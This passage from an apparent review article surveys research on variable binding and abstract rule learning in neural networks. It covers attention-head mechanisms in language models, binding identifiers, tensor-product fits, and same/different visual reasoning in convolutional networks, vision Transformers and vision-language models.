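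This reply is strongest where the encoder must learn something the design does not supply. In the analogy experiments with squares, no part of the network had processed an object outside the small training range. Normalizing embeddings does not guarantee that they will vary sensibly with size or brightness outside that range, so the encoder had to learn embeddings that roughly did. In the identity-rules task, the rest of the network has to learn which matches distinguish ABA from ABB and how to pick the option that continues the pattern. A random encoder isolates this learning, because the network then learns about the task only in the layers after the comparison.

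The reply does not help with same/different tasks on pairs of whole images. Normalization and the inner product leave almost nothing to learn in these tasks, so the ESBN's perfect score is evidence about its design and hardly any evidence that it learned a concept of sameness. Marcus could also cite the inner product in his favor, as an example of the built-in "compare" instruction he proposed. His objection to Gasser and Colunga's model also applies to CoRelNet and the ESBN. It is weaker against the MLPs trained on random vectors, because their designers supplied a consistent code for each item but no operation for comparing two items.

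## What language models do inside when they follow an abstract rule

Llama3-70B, a large language model from Meta, can usually complete puzzles such as *ga ni ga, li na li, wo fe ?* Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested it on 2,000 of them in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, and it got 95% right. Each puzzle had two complete examples of an ABA or ABB pattern and an incomplete third. The researchers picked the items at random from the English tokens in the model's vocabulary. The model had seen these tokens in training, but almost certainly not in these combinations, so knowing which words tend to go together would not have helped.

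The model might give A and B codes that stay the same whatever tokens fill them, or it might rely on cruder regularities that usually produce the right answer. Researchers can't tell which from the score alone, so they have to examine the model's activations and change them.

### Three kinds of attention head

Yang and colleagues propose that the model works in three stages, each with its own set of attention heads. On the puzzle above, the stages are:

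1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in the early layers, act at the third item of each complete example. The second *ga* matches the first, and the head retrieves a vector that gives the first *ga*'s place in the group, not its identity. The result is a code for A. The second *li* gets the same code.
2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in the middle layers, act at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. They attend to the third item of each example, find the code for A both times, and predict that A comes next.
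3. *Retrieval heads*, in later layers, look for A in the incomplete group and copy the token they find there, *wo*.

The symbol abstraction heads do roughly what the Abstractor does by design, although nobody built this into Llama3. The retrieval heads perform indirection by using the code for A as a pointer to *wo*.

### Separating the role from the token

To test this account, the researchers ran the model on pairs of prompts and copied activations from one run into the other. In one kind of pair, the third item of each example stays the same but its role changes. In the other, the rule stays the same but the last two tokens are swapped. In both cases, the receiving prompt is *ga ni ga, li na li, wo fe ?*, which the model normally completes with *wo*.

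| Prompt that supplies the activations | Its normal answer | Answer if they encode a variable | Answer if they encode a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ni ga ga, na li li, fe wo ?* | *wo* | *fe* | *wo* |
| *ga ni ga, li na li, fe wo ?* | *fe* | *wo* | *fe* |

In the first row, both prompts have the answer *wo*, so copying a code for *wo* would change nothing. Copying a code for B would make the model choose *fe*, the second item of *wo fe*. Yang and colleagues measured how far each copied activation shifted the model's preference from one answer to the other.

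The locations of the effects matched the three stages. With the role pairs, copying mattered at the third item of each example in early layers and at the end of the prompt in middle layers. With the token pairs, it mattered at the end of the prompt in later layers. The researchers then used the same measure to find the individual heads responsible, and those heads attended mostly to the expected positions. This analysis used only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly.

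Yang and colleagues also compared the outputs of the ten highest-scoring heads of each kind across prompts that put the same tokens in different roles. The outputs of symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads were most alike when the variable was the same, while those of retrieval heads were most alike when the token was the same. But the codes for the variables A and B still carried some information about the tokens. They suggest that this may be why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is identical.

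Removing heads showed that the model needs the top-scoring ones. As the researchers removed more of the top-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed low-scoring heads from the same layers instead, they had to remove almost all the heads to get the same effect.

Ordinary *induction heads*, already known from many language models, find an earlier copy of the current token and predict whatever followed it. This would not solve the puzzle, because *wo* and *fe* have no earlier copies. Across all heads, the symbolic induction score had a correlation of only 0.13 with the ordinary induction score, but 0.82 with a measure of how much a head contributes to *function vectors*, which are internal summaries of a task that a model infers from examples. The symbolic induction heads are therefore largely the heads already known to contribute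 to function vectors, under a new interpretation.

That interpretation is hard to confirm with only two rules. "The rule is ABA", "the next variable is A" and "copy the first item" all lead to the same answer on every prompt, so a code for any of them would behave the same way. The experiments show that the code works for many different tokens and that later heads use it to retrieve a new token. The small networks that Li and Webb trained from scratch applied the rule differently, by rotating the vectors for the last two tokens so that the right one lined up with the output.

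### Tags that link names to countries

Ordinary text requires bindings too. Suppose a model reads that Alice's home is the capital of France and Bob's is the capital of Thailand. It can answer that Bob lives in Bangkok only if it keeps the two pairs apart. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that it does so with *binding identifiers*, vectors that act as matching tags:

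- Alice: f(Alice) + e₁
- France: g(France) + a₁
- Bob: f(Bob) + e₂
- Thailand: g(Thailand) + a₂

Here f and g give the vectors for the name and the country, e₁ and a₁ tag the first pair, and e₂ and a₂ tag the second. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose tag is paired with Bob's. Adding tags works here because a Transformer keeps a separate vector for each token. If all four vectors were added into a single sum, the tags would not show which name went with which country.

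Feng and Steinhardt tested this in LLaMA-30B by swapping the tags. They estimated a₂ − a₁ by averaging over 500 samples, then added the difference to the activations for the first country and subtracted it from those for the second. If the tags bind each person to a country, the model should now place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The table shows how often the model's answer still agreed with the text.

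| Tags swapped | Question about first person (%) | Question about second person (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Countries only | 0 | 3 |
| Names only | 0 | 1 |
| Names and countries | 97 | 99 |

Swapping both sets of tags restored the original matches, and accuracy recovered. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97% or higher in every condition, so the effect depends on the vectors' direction. The names and countries were already familiar to the model, and only their pairing was new.

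Tags from one task also work in others, though not equally well. In a task with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones from other tasks. The task's own tags gave 88% accuracy, and guessing would give 33%. Tags from a task about fruit gave 80%, those from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, and those from a task about biographies gave 47%. Every sufficiently large model they tested in the Pythia and LLaMA families used binding identifiers, but they also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

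Later work suggests that the tags encode order. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024), moving activations along a direction that encodes order made models give one entity another's attribute. Feng and Steinhardt also found that the answers hardly changed when they altered the position information attached to the names and countries. The two results could be compatible, because a tag meaning "second pair" may stay in the activations after the model has written it there, even if the token then appears to be somewhere else.

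When each person has several attributes, order along one dimension is not enough to identify each attribute. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) used texts like "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm", followed by a similar sentence about Jose, who was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the activations for the cities formed a rough grid, with one direction for the person's number and another for the relation's number. Berlin would be in the cell for person 2 and relation 2.

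The researchers then asked questions of the form "Sean to Perm, Jose to?" and moved a city's activation around the grid. The model scored the city highest when the activation was in the city's own cell. Shifting the relation number in the example "Sean to Perm" also shifted the model's preference towards the answer for the next relation. Moving activations in random directions had little effect. These codes are more like roles than a single tag is, because they encode both who a fact is about and which relation it concerns.

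These results don't imply that a model keeps the answer in something like Marcus's registers. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) tested Qwen and Pythia models on texts that assign colours to two objects. At the token for one object, that object's colours were only slightly easier to decode than the other's, and the difference faded within about 16 sentences of filler. When a question required the colour, the models appeared to retrieve it from the original text.

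### Looking up by position, name or pointer

A tag for order works well when there are two or three pairs but less well when there are 20. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models then combine three ways of finding the answer. They separated them with pairs of prompts like these:

- Original: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
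- Altered: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues took the activation at the end of the altered prompt, just before the model retrieves its answer, and copied it into the model's run on the original prompt. The answer becomes *jam* if the activation encodes a position ("second person"), *ale* if it encodes the name *Ann*, and *pie* if it encodes a pointer to the answer. They call these the *positional*, *lexical* and *reflexive* mechanisms, respectively.

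The reflexive mechanism is needed for questions such as "Who loves tea?" Tokens in these models can't attend to later tokens, so the vector for *Tim* cannot contain information about the later word *tea*. The model has to use *tea* to find a pointer to *Tim* first. To check that the activation held a pointer rather than the answer itself, the researchers changed the altered prompt so that its answer was *cod*, a word absent from the original prompt. Copying the activation then no longer produced the altered prompt's answer. Copying the activation from one layer later, after the model had retrieved its answer, did produce *cod*.

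With 20 groups, position almost completely determined the answer for the first and last groups. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of answers in Gemma 2 2B, and many of the others came from neighbouring groups. The researchers summarised the mixture with an equation for the score of group i:

score(i) = w<sub>pos</sub> N(i; p, σ²) + w<sub>lex</sub>[i = l] + w<sub>ref</sub>[i = r]

The letters p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. N is a bell curve centred on p, whose width σ depends on where p is in the list. Each square bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the weights w come from fitting the equation to the model's behaviour. On a scale where 1 means identical predictions, the equation scored 0.95 on average. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than giving every group the same probability (0.50).

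The mix also depends on the model's design. Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the analysis on 22 models in *Shifting Mechanisms*. All of them use RoPE, a common way of giving attention information about position. Thirteen apply it the same way in every layer, and the other nine vary it between layers. Position was the most common of the three mechanisms in all thirteen uniform models, while a name or pointer was in all nine others. Position's share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5 72B to 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model.

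Those models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three versions of a smaller model with the same training settings. Limiting half of the attention layers to nearby tokens did not reduce the use of position. Also removing RoPE from the other half cut the ratio of positional answers to name and pointer answers from 0.30 to 0.14. That version was better than the standard model at finding several relevant items in a long text but worse at distinguishing similar names or keys.

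Li and Webb concluded that variety in the data matters more than architecture. This is compatible with Enouen and Galhotra's finding, because Li and Webb asked whether a general code develops at all, while Enouen and Galhotra asked which kind of lookup a model tends to use. But Enouen and Galhotra's results make it harder to describe all of these lookups as variable binding. "Second person" is a role that anyone could fill, whereas looking up *Ann* by name depends on the content and is closer to searching a memory. Neither kind of lookup relies on word associations, because the texts pair names and foods arbitrarily.

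### Fitting tensor products to trained networks

A network might also have Smolensky's structure, in which each filler multiplies its role and the products add up, without anyone having designed it that way. McCoy and colleagues developed a test for this called DISCOVER. It has three steps:

1. The researchers choose the fillers and roles. In the list Q, M, Z, for example, M could have the role "second from the left and second from the right".
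2. They fit a vector for each filler and each role, together with a linear transformation of the total, so that the result is as close as possible to the network's own vector for the list.
3. They replace the network's vector with the fitted one and let the rest of the network produce an answer.

They first tried this on small networks that had learned to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. The networks included MLPs, recurrent networks and two kinds of Transformer. When the roles gave each letter's position from both ends, the networks still answered at least 97% of new lists correctly on average, whatever the design and task. Giving every letter the same role worked badly. Left-to-right positions also worked badly for a recurrent network that reversed lists, so the method can fail even with a sensible choice of roles. Using a letter's neighbours as its role was also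 less accurate, even though it provided 729 roles to fit instead of 21, so a good fit doesn't come just from having more numbers to adjust.

The main test on a language model used GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three kinds of sentence rewriting. The Python task involves literal variable binding. For example, a program might define y as S, M, V and x as U, C, then apply a function to y. McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's vectors for the input in every layer, except those for text that was the same in every problem. With roles tailored to each task, such as "second letter of the list called x", average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original model's on all six tasks.

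The researchers also used the fitted vectors to edit parts of an input. To turn "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into a sentence about polite economists, they subtracted *polite* bound to "object adjective" and added *polite* bound to "subject adjective". They then checked whether the model answered as if it had received the new sentence. Some of the results were:

| Edit | Task | Expected answer (%) |
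|---|---|---|
| Swap two numbers in a calculation | Arithmetic | 97.8 |
| Change which variable a function uses | Python | 96 |
| Move a letter from one list to another | Python | 95.0 |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | Sentence rewriting | 98.0 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | Sentence rewriting | 89.2 |
| Average of all 31 kinds of edit | All six | 90.3 |

When the researchers edited only the target token's vectors, changing a filler still worked almost as well, but moving a token to a new role worked much less well. Information about structure is apparently spread over many tokens, so researchers who examine only the token itself could miss it.

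These results could still come from storing each pairing of role and filler separately, like the John-as-lover and John-as-loved units that Fodor and Pylyshyn described. To test this, McCoy and colleagues left some pairings out of the fitting. For instance, the fitting examples might include *scientist* but never as the subject of a sentence. If the model stored pairings separately, the other examples would not reveal its vector for *scientist* as subject. The best strategy for n missing pairings would then be to match the n leftover words to the n empty places at random, which is right once in n! attempts. The fitted vectors generally did much better than this, though there were exceptions, including GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

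This test withheld pairings from the fitting procedure but not from the model's training, so it shows how the model represents familiar combinations, not whether it can handle new ones. McCoy and colleagues note that networks often fail on new combinations. In one earlier experiment, networks trained on sentences where *hedgehog* appeared only as a subject often made errors when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop systematic codes only for combinations that occur in training.

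The fit does not show that the model multiplies fillers by roles either, because other vector schemes, including Plate's, are special cases of the equation and would fit equally well. The researchers also supplied the roles, so DISCOVER can confirm a structure they propose but cannot find one they did not think of.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that such models are approximately symbolic. They trained a separate network to reconstruct a complex sentence from the vector at its final full stop in a middle layer of GPT-OSS. The network was trained only on the model's own vectors, yet it surprisingly got 96% of sentences right from the fitted vectors and 71% from the model's own. This suggests that the models are only approximately symbolic, because the fitted vectors seem to be a cleaner version of a structure that the model represents imperfectly.

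### Heads that attend to the right place

Attending to the right token does not prove that an attention head binds variables. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) tested this with prompts such as "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome. Alice lives in". In each of three models with about a billion active parameters, Xu chose five heads that attended from the end of the prompt to the correct city, and removed them by replacing their output with an average. For comparison, Xu also removed heads that attend to the previous token, and random heads from the same layers as the chosen five. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

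| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Five chosen heads removed | Previous-token heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 49.0 | +37.4 | −5.8 | −7.6 |
| OLMo 1B | 79.0 | −26.6 | −32.0 | +6.0 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 91.0 | −9.2 | −37.6 | About −6 |

In Pythia, removing the five heads that seemed to find the answer raised accuracy to 86.4%. Four of them mainly attend to the first token of any prompt, and Xu argues that their output interfered with the real computation. When Xu excluded heads of this type and chose five others, removing those lowered accuracy by 16.2 points. But excluding heads this way failed in OLMo, where it ruled out the heads that mattered.

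Xu also studied three other tasks, such as completing a sequence of days or numbers. No two of the 12 combinations of task and model depended on the same type of head to a similar degree. The Pythia result on binding deserves less weight than the others, because we can't learn much about how successful binding works from a model that is right only 49% of the time.

The problem in Pythia is less likely to affect Yang and colleagues' results, because they chose heads by their effect on the answer and examined attention patterns afterwards. Xu's comparison is still a reason not to assume that other models use the same three kinds of head as Llama3-70B. Feng and Steinhardt found binding identifiers in two model families, so these may be more widely shared. Different heads could write and read the same kind of identifier, which Xu's head-removal experiments do not test.

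## Does the comparison carry over to new kinds of images?

Language models receive text already split into tokens, and the ESBN and CoRelNet received images that each contained one character. A photograph isn't divided into objects in advance, so a network has to work out which pixels belong to which object before it can judge whether two objects match. A comparison that succeeds on separate items may fail when the network has to separate them itself.

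### Same and different in a single image

*Not-So-CLEVR* (Kim, Ricci and Serre, 2018) tested networks with two to six convolutional layers, first on the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), a set of 23 puzzles drawn as closed black curves on white. With a million training images per puzzle, the networks learned many of the rules about spatial relations, such as whether two shapes touch, but did worse on rules about sameness. In the hardest puzzle, one shape is a mirror image of the other. No network did significantly better than chance on it, although people had learned the rule from about six examples.

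The puzzles also differ in appearance, so Kim and colleagues built a second test that uses the same images for both kinds of question. Each image contains two small, random square patterns. The network must judge either sameness (whether the patterns are identical) or spatial arrangement (whether they lie side by side or one above the other). It learned the spatial question almost at once in every run. Whether it learned sameness depended on image size. Above 60 by 60 pixels, more than half the runs never got past chance in 20 million images. These are training accuracies, so the networks in those runs failed even on the images they were trained on.

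Enlarging the patterns did not hurt the networks' performance, even though it greatly increases the number of possible patterns, so Kim and colleagues doubt that the networks memorise patterns. They suggest that the networks learn *subtraction templates*, filters with positive weights in one region and negative weights in another, so that identical patterns cancel out. Each template works for any pattern, but only when the pair is in one particular arrangement. A 4-by-4 pattern fits in 729 places in a 30-by-30 image and in 31,329 places in a 180-by-180 image, so larger images need many more templates. If this is right, the networks learned a comparison that generalises across patterns but is tied to particular positions.

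The Relation Network (RN), which treats the cells of an image as objects, had the same trouble and learned nothing at 180 by 180 pixels. Kim and colleagues also tested it on coloured shapes, withholding one of 12 combinations of colour and shape from training. When they withheld cyan squares, for example, the training images still included cyan circles and green squares. The RN reached about 90% accuracy on its training images but stayed at chance on images containing the withheld combination.

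In the 2020 tests by Webb, Sinha and Cohen, an RN did master the same/different task on new items, but it received each item as a separate image and had help from normalization. The RN's failure in 2018 may therefore have been due more to the form of the input than to an inability to learn a comparison.

Kim and colleagues tested how much finding the objects matters by doing that step for the network. They put each pattern in its own image and gave the two images to two copies of one convolutional network, followed by a shared classifier. This *Siamese network* learned to tell whether the patterns were the same within 5 million images at every image size.

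### Ten styles of drawing

Feedforward networks can learn SVRT's basic same/different puzzle, although later writers often took the 2018 study to show that they cannot learn same/different at all, as *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* notes. *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning* reports accuracy above 99% on that puzzle for ResNets, a family of convolutional networks much deeper than those in the 2018 study.

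In those tests, however, the same program drew the training and test images. In *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, Puebla and Bowers (2022) redrew the puzzle in nine more styles, including polygons, thicker lines, filled shapes and arrows. They trained ResNets and an RN on 28,000 images in the original style, then tested them on all ten styles.

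Puebla and Bowers measured the probability that a network gives a random "same" image a higher "same" score than a random "different" image. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect result is 1. This measure is more forgiving than accuracy because a badly placed cutoff between "same" and "different" doesn't lower the score. The table groups the scores into the bands they used. The last column gives the scores for an RN trained on every style except the one in that row.

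| Test style | ResNet-50, original style only | RN, original style only | RN, all other styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular, regular and open polygons | Above 0.8 | Above 0.8 | Above 0.8 |
| Thicker lines | 0.7–0.8 | Above 0.8 | Above 0.8 |
| Scrambled shapes | 0.7–0.8 | Above 0.8 | Above 0.8 |
| Filled shapes | Below 0.7 | 0.7–0.8 | Above 0.8 |
| Random line colour | Below 0.7 | Below 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
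| Arrows | Below 0.7 | Below 0.7 | About 0.7 |
| Bent lines | Below 0.7 | Below 0.7 | Below 0.7 |

Comparing pairs of cells helped, and so did varying the training images. But when networks trained on all ten styles were tested on four new ones, they scored between 0.7 and 0.8 on rectangles and below 0.7 on straight lines, connected squares and connected circles. They had also learned to judge which of two objects was further right, and they did this almost perfectly in all four new styles.

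Puebla and Bowers conclude that the networks had not learned "same" and "different" as abstract relations, but the errors allow a narrower explanation. In most of the new styles, the networks tended to call "different" pairs "same". In a "different" pair of connected circles, both shapes have the same large and small circle, but the top and bottom circles are swapped in one of them. "Different" pairs of arrows or bent lines also have their parts reversed. A network that registers the parts of a shape but not their arrangement would make this mistake even if its comparison were perfect.

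Separating the objects only partly solved the problem. A Siamese ResNet-50 trained on irregular polygons still scored below 0.7 on scrambled shapes and bent lines. But after training on all ten styles, Siamese networks' scores on connected squares rose from below 0.7 to between 0.8 and 0.9.

### Vision Transformers that generalized

A vision Transformer divides an image into square patches and treats them as tokens, so attention can compare distant parts of the image from the first layer. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) started with a vision Transformer already trained on CLIP's task of matching 400 million images to their captions. It then trained the model further on 6,400 same/different images of one kind and tested it on four kinds. None of the objects in the test images appeared in this further training.

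| Trained further on | Squiggles (%) | Handwritten characters (%) | Coloured shapes (%) | Photographed objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Handwritten characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Photographed objects | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

Training on squiggles, the plainest objects, gave by far the best generalization. These figures are medians of five runs, and one squiggle run did much worse. A ResNet with the same pretraining averaged 83.9% on the other three kinds of images after training on squiggles. Without pretraining, both designs performed at chance even on new squiggles.

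The pretrained Transformers also scored 80 to 90% on realistic 3D scenes, though they had not been trained on such scenes. Two copies of an object in these scenes differ in rotation and lighting, so matching pixels would not have been enough.

The features the networks learned to compare depended on their training images. In the coloured shapes, different objects always differed in colour, texture and shape, so a network could use any one of these to test for sameness. The Transformer trained on them judged two objects "same" 89% of the time when they shared colour and texture but not shape. After training on the same shapes in plain grey, it did so only 2% of the time.

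These results go well beyond those of 2022, but the tests differ. The four kinds of object did not include pairs that differ only in the arrangement of their parts, which had caused the worst failures. CLIP's 400 million training images also probably included drawings, letters and household objects, so the network may have seen these kinds of object before, though not while learning the same/different task.

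*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) examines how such networks make the comparison, using images of objects in 16 shapes and 16 colours. CLIP's Transformer reached at least 97% accuracy on new images, both for same/different and for relational match-to-sample with all four objects in one image.

In its first layers, patches mainly attended to other patches of the same object. Around the sixth of its 12 layers, attention moved to the other object in the pair. In match-to-sample, attention between the two pairs peaked after that, and a person might solve the task in the same order. A Transformer trained from scratch on same/different did not develop these stages.

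Causal interventions showed that the early layers store colour and shape separately. When two objects differed only in colour, Lepori and colleagues could change the answer to "same" by replacing one object's colour code with the matching code from another image. They then gave both objects the same artificial colour code. This worked well when the code was a sum of familiar codes, less well when it was a blend of two, and not at all when it was a random vector. The comparison was therefore not fully general. This may matter little in practice, because the early layers might never produce a code resembling a random vector.

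### Practice in learning a new style

Generalization can also be improved without pretraining on millions of images. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (Gupta, Rane and colleagues, 2025) reused the small networks of the 2018 study and changed only the training method. With ordinary training on all ten of Puebla and Bowers's styles, the networks were mostly at chance on new images in those same styles.

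The alternative was *meta-learning*, which trains a network to learn well from a few examples. In each episode, a copy of the network with weights θ takes a training step on 4 to 10 labelled images in one style t:

φ<sub>t</sub> = θ − α∇L<sub>t</sub>(θ)

Here L<sub>t</sub> is the error on that style, ∇L<sub>t</sub>(θ) is the direction in which it rises fastest, and α is the learning rate. The copy, with its new weights φ<sub>t</sub>, then classifies three other images in that style. Training adjusts the *original* weights θ to reduce the copy's errors on those three. Details of particular shapes help little here, because they seldom carry over from the practice images to the other three.

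Gupta and colleagues withheld each of the ten styles in turn. The six-layer network scored about 95% or more on seven of them. Arrows, bent lines and scrambled shapes remained harder, but the network consistently beat chance even on bent lines, the worst of the three. The gain came from the training method, since both methods used the same images.

This is an easier test than Puebla and Bowers's, because the network also trains on 4 to 10 labelled images in the withheld style before it is tested. Ten examples is still very few, and Tartaglini and colleagues cite evidence that infants under a year old need a similar number to generalize the relation.

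### Learning to find the objects

Supporters of the relational bottleneck had mostly assumed that their networks would receive objects already separated. These networks can also be sensitive to small changes. The ESBN, for example, performed significantly worse when other researchers moved the objects slightly or added noise. In *Systematic Visual Reasoning through Object-Centric Relational Abstraction*, Webb, Mondal and Cohen (2023) combined the bottleneck with a component that finds the objects. Their network, OCRA, works in three steps.

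1. *Slot attention* divides the image among a fixed number of vectors called slots, which compete for each location. Each slot updates itself from the locations it has won, and after several rounds it should represent one object. OCRA then computes two vectors for each slot, z for the object's features and m for its position.
2. For every pair of objects i and j, OCRA computes

   r<sub>ij</sub> = (z<sub>i</sub>W<sub>z</sub> · z<sub>j</sub>W<sub>z</sub>)W<sub>r</sub> + m<sub>i</sub>W<sub>m</sub> + m<sub>j</sub>W<sub>m</sub>

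   where the W terms are learned weights and the last two terms record where the objects are.
3. A Transformer receives these pair vectors and gives the answer.

For an ABA row, the Transformer learns that the objects on the left and right match, but not what they look like. The OCRA paper calls this explicit variable binding, with positions as the variables. But OCRA binds relations to positions, whereas the ESBN bound items to keys. The weights W<sub>m</sub> must also transform position linearly, because a more flexible transformation could let information about shape through.

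Slot attention was first trained to reconstruct random scenes. For the tests with new objects, the designers withheld those objects from this stage too, which makes the test stricter than one that uses CLIP. OCRA was tested on the ESBN's four tasks, with all the objects in one display and each object shifted by up to five pixels. In the hardest condition, it was trained on five objects and tested on the other 95. In a 3D version, it was trained on small and medium rubber cubes in four colours, then tested on large metal spheres and cylinders in four other colours.

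The designers report that OCRA generalizes about as well as the ESBN and CoRelNet did on separate items, and that it beats rival networks in most settings. One of those rivals used slots without a bottleneck, so finding the objects does not fully explain OCRA's advantage.

Results for other designs have been less encouraging. *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023) tested three kinds of remedy on the same/different task. In *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks* (2024), networks with object representations beat a ResNet-50 on the simpler tasks but still struggled with the harder ones. Like the Siamese results, this suggests that representing objects separately helps but doesn't guarantee that a network learns a general comparison.

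### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can also fail to keep objects separate. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) reports that they are noticeably worse at identifying objects and their features when scenes are cluttered or objects share features. In one example, a model assigns parts of adjacent blocks to a single object. This is a failure of feature binding, but the mechanisms that prevent it look much like variable binding.

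One source of error is specific to models such as CLIP, which compress a whole image or caption into one embedding. They may mix up which colour goes with which shape when matching images to captions. According to *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026), the image embeddings contain the correct pairings, since a simple classifier can learn to recover them. The paper attributes the mismatch between image and caption to the complicated way the model combines concepts into objects.

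Models that generate answers can also look up an object by its place. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) found *position IDs* in these models, which are codes for a place in the image that do not depend on what is there. One set of attention heads computes an object's position ID, and another set uses it to retrieve the object's features. This is indirection, with a place in the image as the pointer. Position IDs resemble the binding identifiers that Feng and Steinhardt found in text.

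In 2026, Cui and colleagues found that such codes get most of their information about the order of the objects from the vision encoder and some from the language model. The same mechanism operates on natural images, where strengthening the codes corrected some binding failures. In those cases, the model evidently had a way to bind the features, but the signal was too weak for it to work reliably.

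Training on images may also change how a model handles bindings in general. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) found that such training moved models away from looking up an item by its order in the sequence and towards matching its content. Large vision-language models relied more on content than the corresponding language models did. The paper calls this strategy "symbolic", while Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the same lookup by name "lexical". *Visual symbolic mechanisms* uses "symbolic" for nearly the opposite, a code that ignores content. The findings are compatible, because an object's place in a picture is not the same as its order in a sequence.

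In October 2026, *What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* introduced a benchmark for binding among many similar objects. According to the paper, both people and current models are prone to binding errors in this setting. A typical question is how many transparent utensils with purple lids are between the gas stove and the blue kettle. A model must check that every utensil it counts has all of these features.

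## Does any of this count as genuine abstraction?

Two researchers could agree on every result so far and still disagree about whether a network has learned an abstract rule. One might be satisfied once the rule works on new images. The other might want to find something inside the network that stands for A, whatever A happens to be. The dispute is therefore partly about words, and it helps to separate four things that people look for when they ask about abstraction:

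- *Extension*: the rule works for items that never occurred in training.
- *Invariance*: the code for a variable stays the same whatever item fills it.
- *Causation*: the network uses that code to produce its answer.
- *Recombination*: the network can combine its variables into rules it has not met before.

### Meeting one criterion and failing another

Tong and Pehlevan's small networks show that a network can extend a relation to new inputs without having an invariant code for a variable. They judge whether two new vectors are the same by subtracting one from the other, and nothing in them represents a variable.

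*Syntax vs. Semantics* reports that a Transformer's internal states for each variable cluster together across programs, but this can't show whether the model's answers depend on the clusters. The clusters may also represent variable names rather than placeholders, because a code for the letter x would look the same in every program too.

A code can also cause the answer without being invariant. When a language model looks up a person's favourite food by name, as in the tests by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the activation for *Ann* determines the answer but would differ for *Joe*.

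The networks that McCoy and colleagues trained to reverse lists nearly meet the criteria of invariance and causation, but not recombination. When the researchers edited the code for one letter in one position, the output almost always changed as predicted. But the networks could only reverse lists. No input would have made them copy one, even though copying requires the same letters and positions.

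A large language model may have the opposite problem. It can combine rules in many ways, but Lazić and colleagues found that tokens absent from training end up with almost identical vectors. A rule that depends on telling two such tokens apart would probably fail.

### The argument that networks have acquired variables

The case that language models have learned variables rests on four premises:

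1. Language models follow abstract rules such as ABA.
2. The items in the tests are arbitrary, so associations between particular items cannot explain the models' success.
3. The models contain codes for A and B that stay the same whatever tokens fill those roles.
4. Changing these codes changes the answer in the way the rule predicts.

If all four are true, the models have variables and use them. Critics can object to each.

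The tests are narrow. Yang and colleagues used only two rules, each with three items and always in the same layout, and a mechanism that works in one layout may fail in another. In an example from Griffiths and colleagues, a model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers have traced the attention heads that produce this answer, but the mechanism fails after small changes in syntax.

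This objection weakens claims about mechanism more than claims about ability. In the four experiments in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), language models learned logical rules from examples, put them into words and revised them to fit the evidence. These rules go well beyond ABA and ABB, but the models' success does not show that they used the same three kinds of attention head.

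The test items are arbitrary, but the tokens appeared in Llama3-70B's training data, so the model could have learned separately for each one that it matches itself. One of Li and Webb's networks, with a vocabulary of only 100 tokens, may have done this, since swapping the codes for the two rules rarely changed its answer. In networks with larger vocabularies, the swap nearly always changed the answer, which makes a token-by-token solution less likely in a large language model.

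Even a systematic code may cover only the items in a model's training data. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with word2vec, an older program that learns one vector for each word. Its best-known regularity is that *king* minus *man* plus *woman* is close to *queen*. Later work has questioned how well this holds, but even if it held perfectly, word2vec would have no suitable vector for *queen* if the word had been missing from the training text, because the program is a lookup table.

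*From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought* (2025) makes a related objection, that Transformers lack fully flexible binding because they depend on the combinations of properties in their training examples and often struggle to bind elements into statistically unusual relations. It argues this partly on the grounds that a Transformer's attention is a function of its training set. But every learned ability depends on training, so that argument would count against flexible binding in any learner. The relevant test is whether binding fails for new combinations, and Wu and colleagues' network bound letters to numbers in pairings withheld from its training.

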